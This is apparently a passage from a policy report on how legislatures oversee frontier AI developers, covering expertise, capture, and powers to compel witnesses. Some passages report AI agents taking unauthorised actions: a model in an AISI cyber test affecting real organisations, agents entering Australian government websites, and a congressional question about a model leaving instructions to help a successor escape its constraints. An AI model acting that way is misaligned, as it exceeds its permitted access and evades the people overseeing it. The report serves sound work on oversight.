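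More access would not answer every question. At the New York hearing, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. They may have been evasive, but METR found that much of the private evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A committee with the same documents would have been uncertain too, and might have found it harder to tell which disagreements mattered.

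### The skill to interpret evidence

Important facts can go almost unnoticed even after a company publishes them. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It disclosed in the August report that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the document, yet most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. A committee's staff would have needed to read well into the report and know what the filters were for to see why the committee should ask about the gap.

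An earlier review shows how much skill such reading can take. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A careful generalist with the survey data could have caught that. But METR also judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It also said the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it fully. Probably only someone who knew the field would make those criticisms.

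METR accepted the company's conclusion anyway, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested the model was not capable enough. A committee that found the same faults would have had no tests of its own. It might have raised a false alarm, or dropped a valid objection when the company insisted its conclusion was right.

Committees have very few staff for the work they do. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed ten staff. Three were subject specialists, two were clerks, four handled administration and communications, and one was a fellow from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which advises MPs and peers. They dealt with more than 100 written submissions and 33 witnesses for the inquiry into AI governance, while the committee also had to follow the rest of science policy. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical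 staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Committees can hire part-time specialist advisers, but a few days of advice can't replace a team that works on the models every week.

The committee's final report shows how little it could establish for itself. There had been reports that the institute was struggling to get access to developers' unreleased models. After a 19-month inquiry, members called these reports a major concern "if accurate". They also recommended that policymakers concentrate on testing models' outputs, since the models' inner workings may remain impossible to explain. The advice was sensible, but the committee had nobody who could carry out the tests.

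Some committee members are experts themselves. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) records an exchange in March 2026 about the "Drayson partitions", a rule that had protected research grants from the rising costs of large scientific facilities. Baroness Willis, an ecologist, asked the science minister about the removal of the partitions, and he denied that any hard partition had existed. Lord Drayson, the former science minister they were named after, was sitting on the committee and explained why the protections had been introduced. A minister would find it difficult to mislead such a panel about science funding, but few legislators have comparable experience of building or testing frontier models.

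### The OpenAI hearing in Sydney

The Australian joint committee questioned OpenAI's Jason Kwon on 6 October about the agents that had got into government websites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening apology, in which he admitted that the company "should have handled our response better". He also described new measures to prevent a repeat. Pearlman (2026) observes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI avoided some of the publicity because its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend.

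Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian the next day that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, Senator Jonno Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions himself. Brookes (2026) describes the argument in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*.

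Duniam's complaint was understandable, but finding good questions is the committee's job. By the time Walsh appeared, the committee had already questioned Kwon and sent its advice to the prime minister. The British business committee arranged its October hearing better, hearing from AI specialists before the companies. But members had only about an hour to turn the specialists' evidence into questions, so staff would do better to consult the specialists days in advance.

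Anthropic's evidence in Sydney was another opportunity for expert questioning. The company said it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Four weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its first search for incidents had missed one. A well-briefed member could have asked which transcripts the new review covered, how the search identified government systems, and whether anyone outside the company had checked the result. The company could have answered these questions without revealing trade secrets.

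### Technology assessment offices

Some legislatures have tried to solve the skills problem by creating a technology assessment office, like the French one that worked on nuclear waste. The best-known example is the US Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created it in 1972, when many members felt they depended too heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board.

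A study usually began with a congressional committee's request, which the board had to approve. A small team of analysts then recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. The team commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to a wide range of reviewers. The finished report set out several policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one. After the board authorised publication, the analysts briefed the committees.

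This procedure produced careful work, but a full study often took between one and two years. If the trend that the British minister for AI cited in September continued, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can finish would double every five months, growing about twelvefold in 18 months. An office that used this procedure would need to publish short updates during a study to avoid describing only models that were no longer in use.

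Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and they stopped funding the office the next year. Critics said its studies came too late and duplicated work available elsewhere. Some Republicans also remembered its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the office had become carefully neutral because it served many committees with competing interests. Neutrality may have made the office useful to many members without giving any of them a strong reason to defend it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken on some of the office's work.

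European legislatures chose different designs:

| Office | Founded | Who writes the studies | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | 1972 (closed 1995) | Permanent staff and outside contractors | Full report, often after one to two years |
| French parliamentary office | 1983 | MPs and senators, helped by officials | Full report, with shorter briefings |
| Britain's POST | 1989 | Advisers and visiting doctoral researchers | Short briefing, usually within months |
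| German office at the Bundestag | 1990 | Researchers at an outside institute, under contract | Full report, with shorter papers on request |

POST's briefings suit a member who needs to understand a subject before a hearing. They summarise published research, and POST does not test models. In France, the legislators who study a subject can later vote on the law, as Christian Bataille did on nuclear waste, but they have to fit the research around their other duties. The German parliament's research committee chooses what its office studies and can get an answer quickly. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the office gave the committee a paper on the technology and its likely effects.

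None of these offices has a right to see a developer's unreleased models, but they can help a committee understand what is public and decide what to ask for. The American office could go further on defence because the government held the secrets and some of the office's analysts had security clearance. For its 1988 study of missile defence, it gave Congress a classified report and left some chapters out of the published version. An office for AI could work the same way if someone first obtained the evidence from the companies.

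### Whether better advice changes decisions

Some evidence suggests that legislators act on technical advice. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The review gave opponents of the tests a respected source to cite, but unions and civil liberties groups were also campaigning for a ban, so it can't be attributed to the review alone.

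Experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer arranged for legislators in one American state to receive briefings on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were more likely to co-sponsor the bills they had been briefed on. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

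Reminder letters are cheap and hardly anyone opposes them, whereas a law requiring tests of frontier models would be expensive for powerful companies and its benefits would be uncertain. The experiments therefore suggest that good briefings could improve the details of an AI policy, but they give less reason to expect briefings to persuade a reluctant government to adopt one.

Expert witnesses may have less effect than in-house staff, because committees don't invite them only to learn. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, uses data on more than 755,000 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. It shows that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite and how much they turn to outsiders for information. A chair who has already settled on a position can usually find a qualified witness to support it. An adviser who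 works for the whole committee is harder to select for their support, and can point out when a witness has left something out.

### An institute that reports to a committee

A committee could avoid building its own laboratory if a technical institute tracked frontier models and reported to it regularly. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic gives an idea of what this would involve. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Committees use much the same methods, but METR's staff knew what to ask and could compare the answers with their own tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, in a pilot study of risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

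In Britain, the obvious candidate is the AI Security Institute, whose tests can reveal things that a hearing would not. In one set of cyber tests, its staff asked Mythos 5, running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

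The institute published an account of the incident on 4 August, although the account reflected badly on both the model and the institute's own precautions. The institute has since changed the practice, and in October it published a further investigation alongside Anthropic's. This is encouraging evidence that a government body can report unwelcome facts, including its own mistakes. The incident also gave parliament a reason to scrutinise the institute as well as rely on it.

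But the institute depends on the developers' consent. Britain's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not legally binding, so a company could narrow the institute's access after a damaging report. Anthropic appears to have continued to co-operate after August, but another company might not. The institute's staff might also soften a report without being asked, for fear of losing access, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

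The institute's officials also answer to ministers. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. The institute's director can explain a test result to MPs, but isn't free to tell them that ministers ignored his warning about it.

Ministers can also say very little. In February a parliamentarian asked what the government had concluded about whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Narayan replied in March with four sentences about the institute's purpose and did not answer the question. If a developer refused the institute access, ministers who had defended the voluntary approach would have a reason to keep quiet, and the committee might again have to rely on press reports.

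An evaluator outside government would not have to answer to ministers, but it would still need the company's permission. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR published its assessment three weeks later, after the company had removed most of the best evidence. The company could still stop readers from checking the conclusions by withholding the evidence behind them.

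Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, partly because the company could take away any authority METR has. This understates METR's usefulness, since its reviews revealed weaknesses that the public would not otherwise have known about. But METR's dependence on the company is a fair objection to basing parliamentary oversight on such an arrangement, because the company could cut off the evidence when a committee needed it most.

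Parliament already has a better model in its scrutiny of public spending. The National Audit Office employs hundreds of staff and supports the Public Accounts Committee. The office's head is an officer of the House of Commons, has a legal right to see government records and decides what to investigate. A similar AI institute would need a statute giving it access to developers' models and incident records. It could publish most of its findings, give the committee the rest in private, and say each time whether the unpublished material had changed its view.

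The intelligence agencies work closely with the AI Security Institute and might share less with it if it became such a body and answered to parliament. A less risky option would be to leave the institute in government and create a small parliamentary unit with a legal right to see its unpublished results. Ten or so vetted specialists could read those results, prepare members for hearings and warn them when a minister's account was incomplete. The committee would then know roughly what the government knew, but neither would have any evidence the developers had refused to give the institute.

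## Capture by companies and by governments

A committee is captured when it serves the interests of the companies it oversees, or of the government, instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, and the members may not notice it. For example, a committee that depends on AI developers for its evidence may start to see the risks as they do. The powerful US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was captured when it became a promoter of the nuclear industry.

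### Who testifies about AI

A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the witness list supports a weaker claim. Leach classes eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) purely as technology industry. Adding three who have both an industry label and another label makes 11 (52%), and adding two former insiders makes 13 (62%).

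A witness's employer is also a poor guide to the witness's views. Leach classes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, although he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. William Saunders had worked at OpenAI and came to criticise it. Although the witnesses included critics, Leach classes no witness as a current representative of civil society. One did advise a Californian initiative on technology and democracy.

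Leach then looked for ideas that executives put forward and senators repeated. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. Senators also echoed the view that nobody could stop AI's development.

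One of these examples doesn't fit the theory. Nvidia's chief scientist said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. Legislators and executives may have drawn on the same common ideas, and Leach did not compare these senators with colleagues who had heard other witnesses.

Blumenthal still supported regulation after the hearings, and in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, run by an independent body. Altman had suggested licensing at the first hearing, and critics feared it would shut out smaller competitors. A committee can therefore help the leading companies by proposing either strict or weak rules, so capture is hard to recognise from a recommendation alone.

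At the British business committee's hearing in October 2026, four of the 11 witnesses (36%) came from AI companies, almost the same share as in Leach's narrowest count for the Senate. But the British members heard critics before they questioned the companies, and their report called for binding duties that the companies had not asked for. The order of the panels and the members' preparation may matter more than the number of witnesses from each side.

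### Influence outside the hearing room

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are the beliefs of well-informed people, and the interviews can't show how often a company changed a decision. But they suggest that counting only committee witnesses will miss much of the companies' influence.

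Altman attended a private dinner with about 60 members of Congress the night before he testified in May 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Congress Is Racing to Regulate AI* reports that the institute's managing director, Sarah West, thinks such events helped make the hearing friendly. West also objected to executives who encouraged the belief that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand, because legislators who believe this will leave the industry to oversee itself.

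Some committees do hear competing accounts. Lord McNally, a member of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told the House in June that its AI briefings "seemed to come from two directions", one of them the technology sector (Hansard, 2026). Companies also contradict each other. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that local firms told the Australian inquiry in October that the government should not rely solely on American AI giants. They wanted it to buy from Australian companies, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Their evidence gave members an argument against OpenAI's plans, but the firms stood to gain from the policy they recommended.

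### Campaign money and later jobs

American companies appear to value committee seats highly. *Money in Exile* (Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer, 2016) found that when members were forced off a committee because their party had lost an election, businesses with an interest in the committee's work sharply reduced their donations to them. The companies seem to have been paying for access to the committee more than supporting a politician they liked.

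Donations buy access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group described the attendees as donors, senior officials were available three to four times as often as when it described them only as constituents. It is less clear whether companies profit from donating. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared firms whose favoured candidates narrowly won with firms whose candidates narrowly lost, and found no detectable difference in share prices.

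AI companies' backers now spend heavily on American elections. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign organisation with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. This could deter other legislators from regulating AI, even if they receive no money from the group. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so the industry is not united. British law limits what parties and candidates can spend, so election spending is probably a weaker route to capture there.

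The prospect of a job may influence members and staff less visibly. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients were evidently paying for the connection as well as the lobbyist's knowledge. A committee adviser who understands frontier AI is even more marketable, because few people have both technical skill and contacts in parliament. Nobody seems to have counted how many members or staff of AI committees later work for developers.

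In Britain, a parliamentary committee challenged a conflict of this kind involving Matt Clifford, the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who had advised the prime minister on AI. In the House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah described his new job at Anthropic as a "global lobbying role". Much of the agency's research involves AI, and she called holding both posts a "clear conflict of interest".

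She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would protect the agency's independence, and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by recusing the person from individual decisions.

Clifford's quick resignation suggests that a committee can act as a check, but only once an appointment is publicly known. Officials had been willing to let him stay, and the committee might never have asked about the appointment if newspapers had not reported it.

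### An industry the country wants to attract

Legislators can also favour AI companies because they think their voters will benefit. Leach found that executives and senators in the Senate hearings described American AI as a way to protect American values, which makes strict regulation look unpatriotic. A 2025 House hearing was titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The commentary *Congress Asks Better Questions* criticises most of the discussion for assuming that America had to win, but praises some excellent questions about the risks.

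Both main parties in Australia want AI companies to build data centres. Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance argued in The Point that members of the joint committee had given the companies "free rein to advertise". In her view, policymakers were asking what Australia must do to attract investment when they should have asked how companies would make their products safe. She also thought members paid too much attention to AI escaping human control and too little to sexual abuse images and discrimination. Someone worried mainly about frontier risks might have made the opposite complaint about the same hearing, so dissatisfaction with a committee's priorities doesn't prove capture.

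### How governments influence their overseers

Governments can influence a committee before it meets by choosing its members. The government's whip (the MP who organises its votes) and its Senate leader nominate six of the 12 members of Australia's Joint Committee on Human Rights, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Resolution of appointment for the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The resolution also reserves a seat for the Greens. Without such a rule, the larger parties can leave out a small party.

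British whips once had similar power. In 2001, Labour's whips tried to remove Gwyneth Dunwoody and Donald Anderson, two Labour MPs who had criticised the government, from the committees they chaired. The Commons voted down the proposed lists, and both kept their posts.

A government can also delay a report. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, in October 2019. Johnson did not clear it for publication before the December election. When a new committee formed in July 2020, the government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but the members chose another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. Lewis's party expelled him from its parliamentary group, and the committee published the report six days later.

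Most British committees can publish without the prime minister's permission. If a committee on frontier AI accepted the Intelligence and Security Committee's terms in order to see classified test results, the government would have the same opportunity to delay the new committee's reports.

### The marked-up letter in Canberra

The clearest recent dispute about government influence concerns the Australian joint committee's October letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, said Albanese's office had received a copy and annotated it before the committee sent the final version. The news agency AAP saw the annotations and reported in The Queenslander that a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content.

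Pocock concluded that the office had vetted the recommendations in advance and complained that the chair had no time to consider changes. He told AAP he feared the committee's work was serving "a political purpose" instead of providing genuine scrutiny. The co-chairs, Labor's Jo Briskey and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, insisted the committee was working independently. Briskey acknowledged that some members disagreed with the overall approach but said they had reached consensus on the letter.

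The Greens went further and called the 2026 committee captured. One of their senators, David Shoebridge, was deputy chair of the Senate's AI committee in 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia, but he was not on the 2026 committee. Labor, the governing party, held only two of the six seats in 2024, and that committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI. The government's weaker position may have made that recommendation more likely, though the two committees also had different subjects and timetables.

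The annotations prove that the prime minister's office commented on advice addressed to the prime minister, but not that the committee changed anything as a result. A chair might show officials a draft to catch factual errors or learn what the government could realistically do. But Australian committees normally keep their drafts confidential, and "fine" is an odd comment from someone who was only checking facts. Even if no recommendation changed, members may write more cautiously when they know the prime minister's staff will read the draft.

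If officials have approved a committee's recommendations beforehand, the government's later acceptance of them is weak evidence that the committee persuaded anyone.

The opposition had proposed the committee and shared the chair, so the committee was not simply the government's instrument. But rivalry between parties offers less protection against capture when they want the same thing. In a law firm briefing, Webb and colleagues told business clients that the committee gave industry "a fresh opportunity to shape the settings" for AI.

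Pocock attached a 69-page dissent to the final report. CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's weekly paper, summarises the dissent. Pocock accused the two main parties of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He proposed a 5% levy on data centres' revenue and a pause on approving new centres until there were stricter rules. He also opposed any change to copyright law, whereas the committee had recommended changes that it said would ensure creators were paid.

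The final report doesn't read like the work of a fully captured committee. It supported data centres, which suited the industry, but it also backed a safety regulator and payments to creators, which would cost developers money. Pocock thought the safeguards were too weak and in some areas missing. Reasonable legislators could disagree with him without being captured, but the vetting made it harder for the public to trust that they had reached their view independently.

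### Lobbying over laws and regulators

Companies lobby whoever writes and enforces the rules, so replacing a committee with a statute wouldn't remove the risk of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that professionals threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, would also try to influence a central regulator. They might want it to restrict AI to protect their incomes.

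The EU AI Act attracted intense lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 (*Byte by Byte*, 2023). Of these, 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Industry's share was far above its share of witnesses in the Senate hearings. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, since senators also meet lobbyists privately, but it suggests that public hearings can give critics a better chance of being heard.

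OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents that Time magazine obtained. The final act doesn't automatically classify them as high-risk. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these systems with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, a young French developer. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then advising Mistral and owned shares in it.

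The lobbying didn't succeed completely. The agreement negotiators reached that December kept binding duties for the most capable models. Developers then had separate workshops with the experts who drafted the code of practice. A company that loses the argument over a statute can try again when others write the detailed rules. Committees that check those rules in public would make this later lobbying easier to see.

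### What the safeguards achieve

Since 2010, the whole House of Commons has elected the chairs of most select committees by secret ballot. The parties first divide the posts in proportion to their seats, so the governing party still holds most of them. But a candidate needs support from MPs in other parties, and because the ballot is secret, whips can't easily punish MPs for how they vote.

The AI committees offer encouraging evidence. Onwurah and Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, are Labour MPs, and both pressed a Labour government on subjects it would probably have preferred to avoid. Byrne's committee, which has a Labour majority, asked for legislation that ministers had not promised. Elections may partly explain this independence, but Dunwoody was just as independent before they were introduced. Stephen Bates, Mark Goodwin and Stephen McKay studied MPs' attendance and turnover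 on committees from 1979 to 2016 and found little sign that the reforms had made members more engaged.

Some parliaments reserve some committee chairs for the opposition. Canada does this for the Commons ethics committee. Its Conservative chair, John Brassard, was leading a study of AI and its regulation in January (Canadian House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). An opposition chair has little reason to show a draft to the prime minister's office. Government members can still outvote the chair if they have a majority, and the chair may be as keen as ministers to attract AI companies.

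Members of British committees must declare relevant interests, and the public can look up MPs' outside earnings. This helps journalists find conflicts, but disclosure can also make advice more biased. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from assessing AI policy, but the result suggests that a committee should seek a second opinion on a company's evidence instead of relying on a declaration of interest.

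Rules on witnesses can guarantee that opponents get a hearing. In the US House of Representatives, the minority party has a right to call its own witnesses. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* previews a May 2025 subcommittee hearing with one Democratic witness and three from business and free-market groups. The full committee had voted a week earlier for a ten-year halt to state AI laws, so a more balanced panel would have come too late to influence that vote. The Senate removed the halt by 99 to 1 that July.

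None of these safeguards would have prevented the dispute in Canberra. Duniam came from the opposition, the co-chairs' party loyalties were public, and the committee heard from critics such as Toby Walsh. A more useful rule would require a committee to publish any comments on its drafts from ministers' offices or companies, and the changes it made in response. Members could still correct errors before publication, and readers could judge whether the advice was still the committee's own.

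## What committees can compel

An independent committee can still fail if the people it wants to question stay away. Most legislatures let their committees order witnesses to attend. Far fewer committees can punish someone who refuses, and hardly any can block a decision on their own.

### Orders and contempt in Britain

The House of Commons gives its select committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". They normally start by inviting witnesses, most of whom accept. If a witness declines, the committee can issue a formal order, and anyone who defies it commits a contempt of Parliament (an obstruction of its work that the House may punish). Evans (2021), in *Will they come when you do call for them?*, draws on 38 years as a Commons official to explain that Parliament claims it can compel anyone within its jurisdiction but has no means of enforcing the claim.

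The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. In practice, its harshest penalty for an outsider is now admonishment, a formal expression of disapproval. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the main campaign to leave the EU, refused an order to appear before the culture committee. The House then ordered him to attend, its first such order in nearly a century, and he refused again. It admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

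Lying to a committee carries little more risk. Perjury law covers witnesses who lie on oath, but committees seldom use the oath, and prosecutors have never brought such a case. Two witnesses from the newspaper publisher News International misled a committee in 2009–10, and the Commons took until October 2016 to admonish them. According to Evans, nobody has invoked the 1892 act that protects committee witnesses from retaliation, so a whistleblower from an AI company would rely on an untested law.

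In May 2021 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a committee's summons. After a consultation, it cut the maximum sentence in its draft bill from two years to six months and proposed that the Speaker issue the summons. The government responded in October 2022, and the inquiry closed in May 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts*. The House had not created the offence by then.

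Opponents of the proposal did not want juries to decide whether a summons was reasonable, which they saw as a political question. Evans replies that Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and the devolved British legislatures all have statutory powers of this kind and have not used them oppressively. He thinks the powers are rarely used because the threat works. That may be true for local witnesses, but Australia's 1987 act on parliamentary privilege caps a company's fine at A$25,000, which is very little money for a frontier developer. The act also allows six months in prison, but an executive who stays in California has little reason to fear it.

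### How Facebook avoided one summons and lost its papers to another

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's inquiry into disinformation tested these powers against a foreign company. The committee's report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), records that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused three times to appear. The company sent its chief technical officer instead. Zuckerberg did testify to American legislators and appear at the European Parliament, according to Silicon UK.

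The committee tried to increase the pressure by inviting legislators from eight other countries to join it. The 24 members who met in London in November 2018 represented countries with 447 million people, but Zuckerberg still stayed away. A Facebook policy executive was among the witnesses at the seven-hour hearing. The committee wrote that Zuckerberg "has shown contempt" towards Parliament (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, 2019). The statement had no legal effect. A committee can't enforce an order against someone outside the country, and Zuckerberg did not need to come to Britain.

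That same month, the committee ordered Ted Kramer to hand over internal Facebook documents while he was in London on business. Kramer ran Six4Three, an American app developer that had obtained the documents through its lawsuit against Facebook in California, where a court had sealed them. He failed to comply with the order of 19 November, and two days later the committee reported him to the House, according to UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*. The serjeant-at-arms, the official responsible for order in the Commons, reportedly went to his hotel and gave him two hours to comply. Kramer eventually surrendered the documents rather than risk being in contempt.

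The committee published 250 pages of documents on 5 December. They showed that Facebook had let selected companies keep full access to data about users' friends after restricting it for others. In one internal email from 2013, an employee wrote that app developers would have to spend $250,000 a year on advertising to keep their access to data. Zuckerberg replied on his own Facebook page within four hours of publication.

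This is the most impressive use of a British committee's powers against a technology company, but other committees will find it hard to repeat. Cummings defied the same committee in the same year and suffered no practical harm, so the order to Kramer worked largely because he took it seriously. The committee also needed him to visit London while he had access to the documents, which Six4Three had only because American law had forced Facebook to disclose them. In the DCMS Committee's *Chair comments on the Dominic Cummings Matter of Privilege*, its chair, Damian Collins, concluded that the committee's powers had been "tested to their limits and found wanting".

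A committee investigating frontier AI would have the same difficulty with most developers. It could order staff at the London offices of OpenAI or Anthropic to attend, but they might not have the test results or incident records it needed. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee could order its senior staff there to appear. Even a company based in the UK, though, could limit what a committee could obtain by moving the relevant people and records abroad.

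### Subpoenas in the United States

American committees have an advantage because most leading developers are American companies. A congressional subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In most House committees the chair can issue one alone, while a Senate chair usually needs the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote.

The majority party therefore controls the power to compel. In August 2026, House Democrats wrote to AI companies about their recent security incidents, asking 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, points out that members of the minority could not hold a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. They had to ask the Republican Speaker,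 Mike Johnson, to arrange for the chief executives to testify under oath.

If a witness defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. A conviction can bring up to a year in prison, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and the process is slow. In October 2021, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, refused to testify about the attack on the Capitol. He went to prison in July 2024, about 18 months after the committee that subpoenaed him had disbanded. Prosecutors declined to charge two other Trump aides whom the House had referred.

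Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, which suits disputes with companies better because it doesn't depend on the Justice Department. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website. When he refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. In August 2016, about ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to hand over the documents. A well-funded AI company with allies in the Senate could probably delay longer.

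Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. According to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), this will let them subpoena records and compel testimony.

Many of their plans concern the Trump administration, so committees will have less time for AI safety. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, expects hearings with AI executives and subpoenas early in the year, once committees have organised and adopted their rules. It calls enforcement "challenging" and says committees prefer to negotiate a compromise. Companies also risk prosecution for false statements to Congress, and should assume that anything they hand over will become public.

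The newest promises in the tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Nvidia and chip export controls, which have little to do with whether developers can contain their models. A committee that focused on containment could subpoena existing documents and testimony about an accident its members already knew about, but it still couldn't use a subpoena to make a company run a new safety test or report its next accident.

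### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a committee much greater power over a dangerous new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with at most five in each group from the same party.

Congress sent every bill on atomic energy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could propose legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether Congress should copy it. The committee usually sent identical bills to both chambers. If the chambers passed different versions, members of the same committee negotiated the final text. Other members of Congress rarely knew enough to challenge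 the committee.

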